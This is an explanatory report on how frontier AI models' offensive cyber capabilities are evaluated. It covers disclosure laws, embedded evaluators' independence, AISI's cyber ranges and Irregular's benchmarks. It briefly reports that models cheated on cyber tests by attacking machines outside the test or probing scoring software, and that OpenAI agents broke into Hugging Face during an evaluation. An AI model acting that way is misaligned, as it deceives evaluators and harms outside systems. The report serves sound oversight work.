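California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and mitigations. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that involved none could comply by saying so. The law also requires developers to follow their published frameworks. This can make a voluntary promise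 to use third parties enforceable, but a loosely worded one, such as a promise to use them where feasible, is hard to break.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also covers cyber activity narrowly. It includes attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that made human hackers ten times more productive might cause the same damage but fall outside that part of the definition.

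New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it resembles California's law in its treatment of frameworks and third parties, so it too requires developers to describe outside testing but not to arrange it. Illinois' SB 315 goes further by introducing annual audits from 2028. An audit is closer to a review than to a test, though, because an auditor can confirm without running the model that a developer ran every evaluation its framework mentions.

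In summer 2026, the US federal government began a process for benchmarking frontier models. Its standards centre, CAISSI, has partnered with the company Scale, which has published a first benchmark. A common benchmark makes it easier to compare models from different companies, but it does not by itself require companies to submit their models.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four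 firms*, describes its commitment as independent assessments of its safety controls. Under either description, a company could keep the pledge by hiring an auditor who checks its controls but never tests whether a model can break into a network. Anthropic and OpenAI have nonetheless cited the accord when announcing programmes that go beyond an ordinary audit.

### The parts of independence

An evaluator's independence depends on who pays, who chooses the tests, how much access the evaluator gets, how long before release that access begins, and whether the evaluator may publish its findings. An evaluator can be more independent in some of these respects than in others.

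Payment matters because a contractor with few possible clients has a reason to avoid annoying them. A non-profit doesn't need fees if it raises enough money elsewhere. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But developers can offer evaluators other things of value. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early evaluations as informal pilots for which companies gave it non-public access and compute credits. METR wanted formal arrangements and access commitments instead, which would make it harder for a company to withdraw such benefits from an evaluator that criticised it.

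The choice of tests can determine the result before anyone runs the model. In a cyber evaluation, someone has to decide whether the simulated network has defenders and whether the attacker starts inside it. A developer may have good reasons to order a narrow test, such as having to make a decision about one threshold. But if the developer sets all the conditions, even an honest evaluator may end up correctly answering an unimportant question.

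When METR tested GPT-4, it concluded that a reliable judgement would require access to the final version of the model and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further). A cyber evaluator also needs a version without the usual safeguards, since otherwise a low score may show only that the safeguards work. A tester using such a version depends on the developer even if someone else funds the work, and must also meet the stricter security demands that followed the incidents of 2026.

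Early access doesn't guarantee enough time. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR was concerned that it had less time to test o3 and o4-mini than it had for the earlier o1. METR expected that more effort to elicit the models' abilities would have produced higher scores. A rushed test is therefore likely to underestimate a model's abilities, which favors a company that wants to release it.

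Finally, if a developer can block publication, readers who find no report can't tell whether nobody ran a test or the developer suppressed the result. They also learn less from the reassuring reports that are published, even honest ones, because they don't know how many others were blocked.

### What came of the September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator works on the company's premises and can examine its internal records and tools as well as its models.

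Anthropic began giving METR such access in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR may publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

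METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic is building three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and may publish without approval. "Independent evaluator" can therefore mean very different things even at one company, and readers need to know an evaluator's tier before relying on its report.

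OpenAI moved more cautiously. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the company had published four areas for outside assessment and seven principles, one of which gives it time to fix problems before findings are published. One of the four areas was the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, including cybersecurity, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*.

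OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their work concerns how models behave in training and internal use, and whether OpenAI's tests and monitors catch misbehaviour. Apollo is to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and Goodfire is to analyse what happens inside models during training. None of the four is assigned to measure cyber capability, although OpenAI had named it as an area for outside assessment less than two months earlier.

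The terms also fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce, one of the assessors, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models, selected evaluations and a large number of past transcripts. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on models that only OpenAI's staff use. A board committee will receive the full version. Transluce will also report publicly which requests for access OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

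Apollo has four months and a team of six. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms of Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say that it refused.

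Critics focused on assessors' contact with employees. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argues that employees tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration, called the programme a retreat from Altman's commitment. They may have a grievance, but they had worked closely with outside investigators and knew what access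 those investigators had needed.

The missing standards explain why a first pilot might be short, but not why OpenAI offered less than Anthropic had given METR a month before.

| | Government institute (AISI) | Paid contractor | Embedded evaluator, METR at Anthropic | Embedded evaluator, Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers | The developer | METR raises its own funds; Anthropic provides hardware and office space | No fee; OpenAI pays for computing and workspace |
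| Who chooses the tests | The institute | Developer and contractor agree them | METR, across risks, incidents and safety practices | Agreed scope, with some of Transluce's own tests |
| Depth of access | The model, in some tests without its cyber safeguards | The model, as far as the contract provides | Internal tools and systems close to those of Anthropic's risk staff | A few models, their raw reasoning, selected evaluations and transcripts |
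| Time before release | Whatever the developer allows | Depends on the release schedule | Continuing presence, not tied to one release | Six weeks, not tied to one release |
| Freedom to publish | Publishes its own findings | Depends on the contract; results often appear in the developer's system card | No prior approval, limited redactions | Redactions on request, nothing on internal-only models |

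### Can a chosen tester check the developer?

The objection to all these arrangements is that the developer picks its own examiner. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the assessors investigate, or let it set different terms for each of them. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements confirm the facts the article relies on. Refusing payment doesn't fully answer the objection, because an unpaid evaluator still wants to be invited to evaluate the next model. Anthropic recognises this problem in its rule against reviewers who depend entirely on AI companies.

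The argument for using testers the developer trusts is that only they get deep access early enough for it to matter. Uninvited outsiders must wait until the model is released, when attackers can use it too, and then test a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, defended the pilots on the grounds that they give testers access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. The argument has some force for cyber, because a test of the public version could badly underestimate what the model can do once someone gets past its safeguards.

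A developer's influence distorts some kinds of results more than others. On a cyber range, the model either takes over the network or doesn't, so a contractor would have to lie to misreport the outcome. Influence is more likely to affect which network the contractor uses, how long it keeps trying and what it publishes. A paid tester's finding that a model is dangerous therefore deserves more trust than a finding that it is safe, since the client would usually prefer to hear that it is safe. Irregular's conclusion that GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities is credible partly for this reason. This reasoning is weaker for a company that also sells cyber tools, because impressive hacking results may help it find customers.

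Outside investigators can have a developer's trust and access to its offices and still lack the time to examine the evidence properly. This happened after OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI chose two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit to investigate and let them into its offices, first for two days and eventually for six. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

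The reply shows that testers need the developer's cooperation, but not that the developer must choose them. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners in the largest banks. But a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR. AISI is between these two cases because it has its own budget and builds its own tests, but has no legal power to demand a model before release.

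A power in the EU's AI Act comes closest to the banking model. The European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. It can do this when a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The experts would work for the regulator, and a developer that refused access could face a fine. But the power is meant for investigations, and a developer does not have to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model.

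## Simulated networks at the UK AI Security Institute

Through the first half of 2026, AISI compared models on two cyber ranges of its own. The Last Ones simulates a company's office network, and Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, computer equipment that runs machinery in power plants and factories. AISI sets models from different companies the same goal on the same network, so readers can compare developers. Readers can't make that comparison from OpenAI's system cards, which report results on a range that OpenAI built for its own models.

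### Inside The Last Ones

The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four subnets, which are separate sections of one network. Experts planted a chain of weaknesses in the machines and their services, so a route to the end exists and the designers know every step.

The model starts with a connection to the network but no credentials, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Its goal is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. To do this, it has to exploit flaws, steal credentials, move between machines and reverse-engineer software. The attack has 32 steps in nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The Decoder reports that the milestones run from initial reconnaissance to full takeover of the network.

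The model acts through an agent, a program that passes its commands to a computer and returns the output. AISI used a standard design called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The agent had the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and some additional cyber tools. A long attempt produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the model periodically summarises the older part of the record and continues from the summary. If the model leaves a password out of the summary, it may have to find that password again.

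Each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens. A full-length attempt costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the same attack.

AISI counts how many of the 32 steps the model completes. Over several attempts, this gives an average number of steps and a number of complete attacks. A model that completed 16 steps in every attempt would have the same average as one that completed all 32 in half its attempts and none in the rest, but only the second would reach the database. During an attempt, the model learns whether it has finished the whole task but gets no feedback on partial progress.

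The count is meaningful only if the model completed the steps by attacking the network. Every model in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tasks, for example by attacking machines outside the test or probing the scoring software for the answer. AISI's staff therefore read the transcripts before publishing capability results. They know of no successful cheating in the published figures, but they could have missed some.

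### Thirty-two steps in a row

A chain of steps shows differences in reliability that single tasks can hide. If a model gets one independent try at each of the 32 steps and succeeds with probability p each time, it finishes the attack with probability p³² and completes an average of p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p) steps before its first failure.

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
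|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |

Models that succeed 90% and 98% of the time on single steps would both score very well on a test of those steps, and an evaluator with few tasks might not be able to tell them apart. On the chain, the first model almost always fails, while the second finishes about half its attacks.

Real agents can retry failed steps, which this calculation leaves out. With one try per step, a model that succeeds 80% of the time at each step would finish fewer than one attack in a thousand. With three independent tries per step, its success rate at each step would rise to 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and it would finish about 77% of its attacks. An agent that notices its mistakes and tries again can therefore finish more attacks than a more skilled agent that doesn't.

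According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, many older models lost track of what they had done, recovered poorly from failures and struggled to plan far ahead, so giving them more time mostly added cost. Models released from November 2025 onwards made much better use of the extra time.

The chain calculation is a poor forecast of how a particular model will do, though, because retries are rarely independent and steps differ in difficulty. A model may fail a step ten times for the same reason, and a mistake about the network may carry over from one step to the next. A model can also pass a dozen easy steps and then stop at a hard one.

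### Results on the two ranges

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps over ten attempts at The Last Ones and never finished. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It finished three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten.

If three of Mythos Preview's ten attempts reached step 32 and all ten averaged 22 steps, the seven failures averaged about 18. That is only slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average. The three complete attacks account for about four fifths of the difference between the two models' averages.

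AISI next tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished two of ten attempts and also averaged around 22 steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported three of ten for GPT-5.5. AISI did not explain the change. It may have tested a different version, since The Decoder's description of the chart in the later report labels the model GPT-5.5-Cyber, although AISI's text calls it GPT-5.5. Chance alone could also explain the difference, because a model with a true success rate of 25% would get different counts in two sets of ten attempts about four times in five.

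The same May report included results for a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, twice as many as the first checkpoint. With so few attempts, luck may account for part of the improvement. But it also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that capability can jump noticeably without a new model release. A developer that relied on the April results would have underestimated its own model about a month later.

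Cooling Tower has only seven steps (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, 2026), yet models took longer to solve it. The first Mythos checkpoint and GPT-5.5 both got stuck in the ordinary office systems that an attacker must get through to reach the industrial equipment, so their failures are weak evidence of whether they could attack that equipment.

Steps also vary in difficulty between the two ranges. On the simple chain calculation, finishing The Last Ones six times in ten requires a success rate of about 98% per step, while finishing Cooling Tower three times in ten requires only about 84%. The same checkpoint produced both results, so the steps in Cooling Tower must have been considerably harder for it. Comparing the number of steps a model completes on each range would therefore be a mistake.

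By July, the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps on The Last Ones. NIST reported that four publicly released closed-weight models, whose developers keep the parameters private, had completed it. The best two completed it in six and seven of ten attempts.

### Models anyone can download

The leading open-weight models were some way behind the closed ones. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so its safeguards are easy to remove and its developer can't withdraw it later. The time open-weight models take to catch up is therefore roughly how long defenders have to prepare for attackers who can use the same capability without restrictions.

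AISI tested two of them in the summer of 2026. GLM-5.2, released in June, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading cyber model even when it came out.

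GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were both cheaper than the closed models, at an estimated $46 and $1.19 per full-length attempt. An attacker could buy about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. That would be a serious advantage if each attempt had a small independent chance of success, but would help very little if every attempt stopped at the same step.

A third open-weight model, Kimi K3, came out in July. In the joint assessment by AISI and CAISI, it reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. Its developer's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The two organisations concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own when someone directed it to and gave it initial access. AISI had reached the same conclusion about Mythos Preview a little over three months earlier.

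Kimi K3 finished fewer attacks than the first Mythos checkpoint, and its average was close to that of Opus 4.6, which was five months older, so three months is too simple an estimate of the gap between open and closed models. Before testing Kimi K3, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months across its cyber tests, compared with six to ten months for models released during most of 2025.

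| Model | Average steps on The Last Ones | Complete attacks | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, first report | About 22 | 2 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, May report | Not reported | 3 of 10 | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Not reported | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
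| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None reported | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | Not reported |

These figures suggest that models fail at particular hard steps. If every step were equally difficult, Opus 4.6, the first Mythos checkpoint and Kimi K3 should have finished about nine of their thirty combined attempts, given the average number of steps each completed, but they finished four. Uneven difficulty would explain the shortfall, because easy early steps raise the average without making a complete attack much more likely. A risk estimate based on average steps could therefore be too high for a model that always stops at the same obstacle. The estimate could also change suddenly once a new model gets past that obstacle.

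### Level on narrow tasks

AISI's narrow suite of CTFs grew from 47 tasks in 2024 to 96 by mid-2026. The security companies Irregular and Crystal Peak Security helped build the advanced tasks, some of which require exploiting flaws in how programs handle memory.

The four difficulty levels correspond to human experience. Technical non-expert tasks suit someone such as a data analyst with little knowledge of security. Apprentice tasks suit someone with roughly one to three years in the field, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten. These definitions have changed over time. In its earlier trends report, AISI described apprentices as having less than a year's experience.

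The leading models scored similarly on this suite. In its first results, Mythos Preview scored about 95% and 85% on the two easier levels, similar to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Those scores alone would not have shown that Mythos Preview could complete The Last Ones while Opus 4.6 could not.

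The expert tasks separated the models better. In AISI's report on GPT-5.5, that model scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%, though the difference between the top two was within the margin of error. The percentages are all consistent with 21 tasks attempted five times each, which would mean GPT-5.5 led by three successes out of 105. Mythos Preview had scored 73% in AISI's first report, so its score changed between reports by more than the 2.8 points separating it from GPT-5.5.

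GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels of the narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it completed an average of 11 steps to Opus 4.6's 16. Two models can apparently have similar individual skills while one is much better at using them in sequence.

AISI is cautious about this comparison because it has many narrow tasks and very few ranges. A model might also do badly on a network because of one obstacle it happens to handle poorly. When a model stalls, the record of its progress doesn't show whether it lacked the skill for that step or lost track of a long plan. Narrow tasks are better for finding out which skill a model lacks. If a model stalls on reverse engineering in a range, for instance, an evaluator can check its results on narrow reverse engineering tasks.

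### Measuring ability in human hours

AISI also uses the narrow suite to estimate a model's cyber time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes.

To estimate the horizon, AISI assigns each task a human completion time. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It runs the model on all the tasks and fits a curve that relates human completion time to the model's chance of success. The 80% horizon is the completion time at which the curve falls to 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

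AISI uses the horizon to describe progress as a doubling time. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate for models since late 2024 was 4.7 months. The horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second.

The February estimate of 4.7 months moves only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. METR's data on software tasks, a related but broader field, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the 4.7-month trend predicted. AISI could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

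By that point, the suite had become too easy to show the task length at which a model starts to fail. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. The lengths of these six tasks are also uncertain, because AISI has few timings from human experts for them.

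The horizon also depends on how many tokens a model may use. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is for narrow tasks and is separate from the 20 hours that AISI estimates a human expert would need for The Last Ones. It is probably extrapolated beyond the tasks AISI can check, since the longest task in the suite in May was 12 hours.

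AISI doesn't use its ranges to estimate the horizon, because it had only two of them when it made these estimates. The later Mythos checkpoint completed a task that would take a human about 20 hours in six of ten attempts. This doesn't show that it could complete other tasks of that length as often, and the three completions in ten attempts at Cooling Tower are a reason to doubt it.

### A range without a planned route

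AISI needed harder tests, so it built a series of new ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest was Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company. The simulated network has three systems of user accounts and permissions, one each for the corporate network, its management and the research division. The model starts on a Kali Linux machine with network access but no login credentials. It must gain administrative control of the research division's Windows machines and prove it by retrieving a scrambled copy of the chief administrator's password.

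Zero Energy has no planted route, so AISI has no list of steps to tick off, and the main result is whether the model reached the goal.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI's view that the results "highlight a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026", when Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones.

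GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security reports that its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

On Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. A model could succeed on The Last Ones by recognising one planted weakness after another, but no particular line of attack was guaranteed to work on Zero Energy, so the behaviour there is better evidence that a model could deal with an unfamiliar network.

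Although Zero Energy's range had no planned route, a mistake in the set-up of the company's router let the models reach protected internal services directly. AISI had intended them to break into the company's outward-facing machines first. The runs therefore show what the models can do from inside the network, but not whether they could have got inside without the mistake.

AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, though it had allowed access as standard in its cyber tests until an incident in July 2026. For the next version, it plans to isolate the parts of the network from each other more strictly and to test models starting both outside and inside the network.

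## Commercial evaluators and tests on real software

Irregular, which helped AISI build the advanced tasks in AISI's narrow suite, also tests models for their developers. *A Frontier Fortnight* lists OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models Irregular examined in 2025. Irregular's newest tests use real phones, databases and browsers instead of a simulated company.

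### What a contractor adds

OpenAI and Anthropic employ their own security experts, so a contractor has to offer something they lack. Irregular offers, among other things, challenges that no model has seen. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that top scores on Cybench, a public benchmark of CTF tasks, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Some scores for older models include a downward correction for contamination, which happens when a benchmark's solutions get into a model's training data. To avoid this, Irregular keeps its own challenges private and publishes only aggregate results, so outsiders can't check whether a challenge it calls hard is hard.

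A contractor that works for competing developers can also compare their unreleased models on the same challenges, which the developers normally cannot do themselves.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that tests on real phones and routers need racks of devices, a way to return each device to the same state after every run, and tight control over what the model can reach on the network. Someone also has to tell manufacturers about the flaws that models find. A developer could do all this itself, but a contractor can spread the cost over several clients.

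### Single skills and whole operations

Irregular has three suites. One of them, the Atomic Challenges, consists of self-contained tasks that each test one skill in network attack, vulnerability research and exploitation, or evasion (getting past defences without detection). The network tasks involve mapping a network, working with its protocols and dealing with components such as firewalls and file servers, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

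The best models scored close to zero on the hard Atomic tasks until mid-2025, but averaged roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes part of the rise to better software around the models rather than to the models themselves. These models wrote correct commands and read logs well, but in larger environments they had the same trouble with planning and recovery that AISI found in older models.

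CyScenarioBench tests this weakness. To build a scenario, Irregular studies real incidents and works out what the attackers decided at each point and what limited their choices. It turns these decisions into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires, and then builds a new environment around it. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes environments in which simulated employees respond to attempts to deceive them, some more warily than others. In some scenarios, the model has to extract a password from a recorded meeting. Monitoring tools react to what the attacker does, unlike the defences on AISI's earlier ranges.

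The suite isolates what Irregular calls orchestration: choosing the next step, remembering which credentials work on which machines, and recovering from mistakes. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reports that no model the company had tested could solve any of the scenarios when it introduced them.

Irregular admits that a simulation cannot fully reproduce a working organisation, and that its measurements of how errors accumulate are coarse. The suite also provides little evidence about how several agents work together. This gap matters more now because, as Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* notes, a swarm of autonomous agents has since sustained a real intrusion for several days.

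The third suite, FrontierCyber, tests a model on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. It gives the model a goal, such as reading a protected file, but contains no planted flaw or intended route to that goal.

### Scoring difficulty

A success rate means little without some idea of how hard the tasks were. Irregular's answer is SOLVE, a method for scoring the difficulty of a challenge from 0 to 10. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* explains that an expert who knows the solution answers a set of questions about four things:

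- how hard the code is to read and understand
- how hard the vulnerability is to find
- how hard it is to build a working exploit
- how much specialist knowledge the challenge requires

A formula then combines the four scores into one that stays close to the highest. An average would understate the difficulty of a challenge whose flaw is obvious but almost impossible to exploit. Challenges that score below 4 suit a newcomer to security research, those from 4 to 6.9 an experienced researcher, and those from 7 to 8.9 an expert. Challenges that score 9 or more need the top people in the field.

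Anthropic used SOLVE in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to measure how well the model found vulnerabilities and developed exploits. Such a scale lets a developer report, for example, that a model reliably solves level 3, struggles at level 5 and fails at level 7, which is more useful than a percentage score on a private test suite.

Irregular checked SOLVE against 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian hacking competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. SOLVE's scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge (on a logarithmic scale) and 72% of the variation in how quickly the first team did so. Those two measures shared about 88% of their variation, so SOLVE came fairly close to the best that anyone could expect. This is decent evidence that SOLVE predicts difficulty for humans, although Irregular picked the 16 challenges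 itself. The results don't establish whether the same challenges are hard for an AI model, and Irregular concedes that the two kinds of difficulty may differ.

SOLVE+ extends the method to whole operations. It adds reconnaissance, staying hidden, deceiving people, and planning to the two skills SOLVE already covered, vulnerability research and exploit development. At each step, evaluators give every skill except planning its own score. If a step has n skill scores c₁ to cₙ, its difficulty is ln(e^c₁ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1)), so the hardest skill largely determines the result. For example, two skills scored 3.0 give a difficulty of 3.7, and skills scored 3.0 and 1.9 give 3.2. The same formula combines the step difficulties into a scenario score, and planning then adds at most two points.

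Length alone can make an operation hard under this formula. Ten steps of 3.0 each, all within a newcomer's reach, combine to 5.3 even before counting planning, and a task at that level calls for an experienced researcher. Irregular scored a ten-step exercise based on the Russian espionage group APT29 at 5.4, although the hardest step scored 3.4.

SOLVE can't score challenges whose flaws nobody has found yet, which are the ones most like a real attack, because the expert has to know a flaw to judge how well hidden it is.

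### Planted flaws or real ones

An evaluator who plants a flaw knows the answer, so they can give every model the same task, say how hard it is and see where each model went wrong. But planted flaws are artificial. They are meant to be found, and they are usually in programs much smaller and tidier than the ones attackers face.

Tests that use known flaws in real software are more realistic, but a model may remember the flaws. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses flaws from Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI also built a version using only flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol.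 Using newer flaws removes the problem for one model, but the next model may have those flaws in its training data.

A search for unknown flaws in current products avoids this problem. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic used such a search to measure Mythos Preview. But this kind of search makes a poor benchmark. The result depends on which product the testers chose, how they set up the model, and luck. Once the maintainers fix the flaw, testers cannot give the next model the same test. A flaw may also be useless to an attacker, for instance because the faulty code never runs in a normal installation.

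FrontierCyber tries to make tests on real products repeatable. Each challenge specifies the system, the goal, and the model's starting position, including its tools, information and budget, but lets the model choose how to reach the goal. One challenge gives the model control of an app with no special permissions on a real phone and requires it to retrieve a file from the Downloads folder. Another requires it to build a website that runs code on the visitor's machine. If a manufacturer fixes the flaw one model used, the goal stays the same and the next model has to find another way to reach it.

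Such a fix changes the challenge, though, and may make it harder, or easier if the flaw is public and the test still uses the old version. Irregular therefore freezes the suite in dated snapshots and compares models only on the same snapshot at the same time. Results from June and September are not comparable even on an unchanged snapshot, because knowledge outside the snapshot has changed. FrontierCyber can therefore rank two models tested together, but it is much less suited to tracking progress over years than a fixed range such as The Last Ones.

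Some challenges deliberately use an old version with a known flaw. Irregular labels these separately because, like ExploitBench, they test only exploitation.

Since nobody knows the solutions in advance, Irregular has to predict how hard each challenge will be. It considers factors such as the programming language, how thoroughly other researchers have searched the product, how strong its defences are and how many flaws an attacker would probably need to combine. It then sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite, and checks its predictions against models' actual results.

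### Who confirms a success

Every FrontierCyber challenge contains a hidden value in the test environment, like the flag in a CTF, which serves as the first proof of success. A convincing but false claim therefore gets no credit. Irregular's experts examine transcripts and exploits when a result needs interpretation. An AI scoring agent helps them, but it can't declare a challenge solved without the proof from the environment.

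Irregular also records partial successes. On one phone, it installs an app with a distinctive name that a web browser cannot legitimately access. If a model that controls only the browser outputs the name, the model has probably found a flaw that leaks information, even if it never reaches the final goal.

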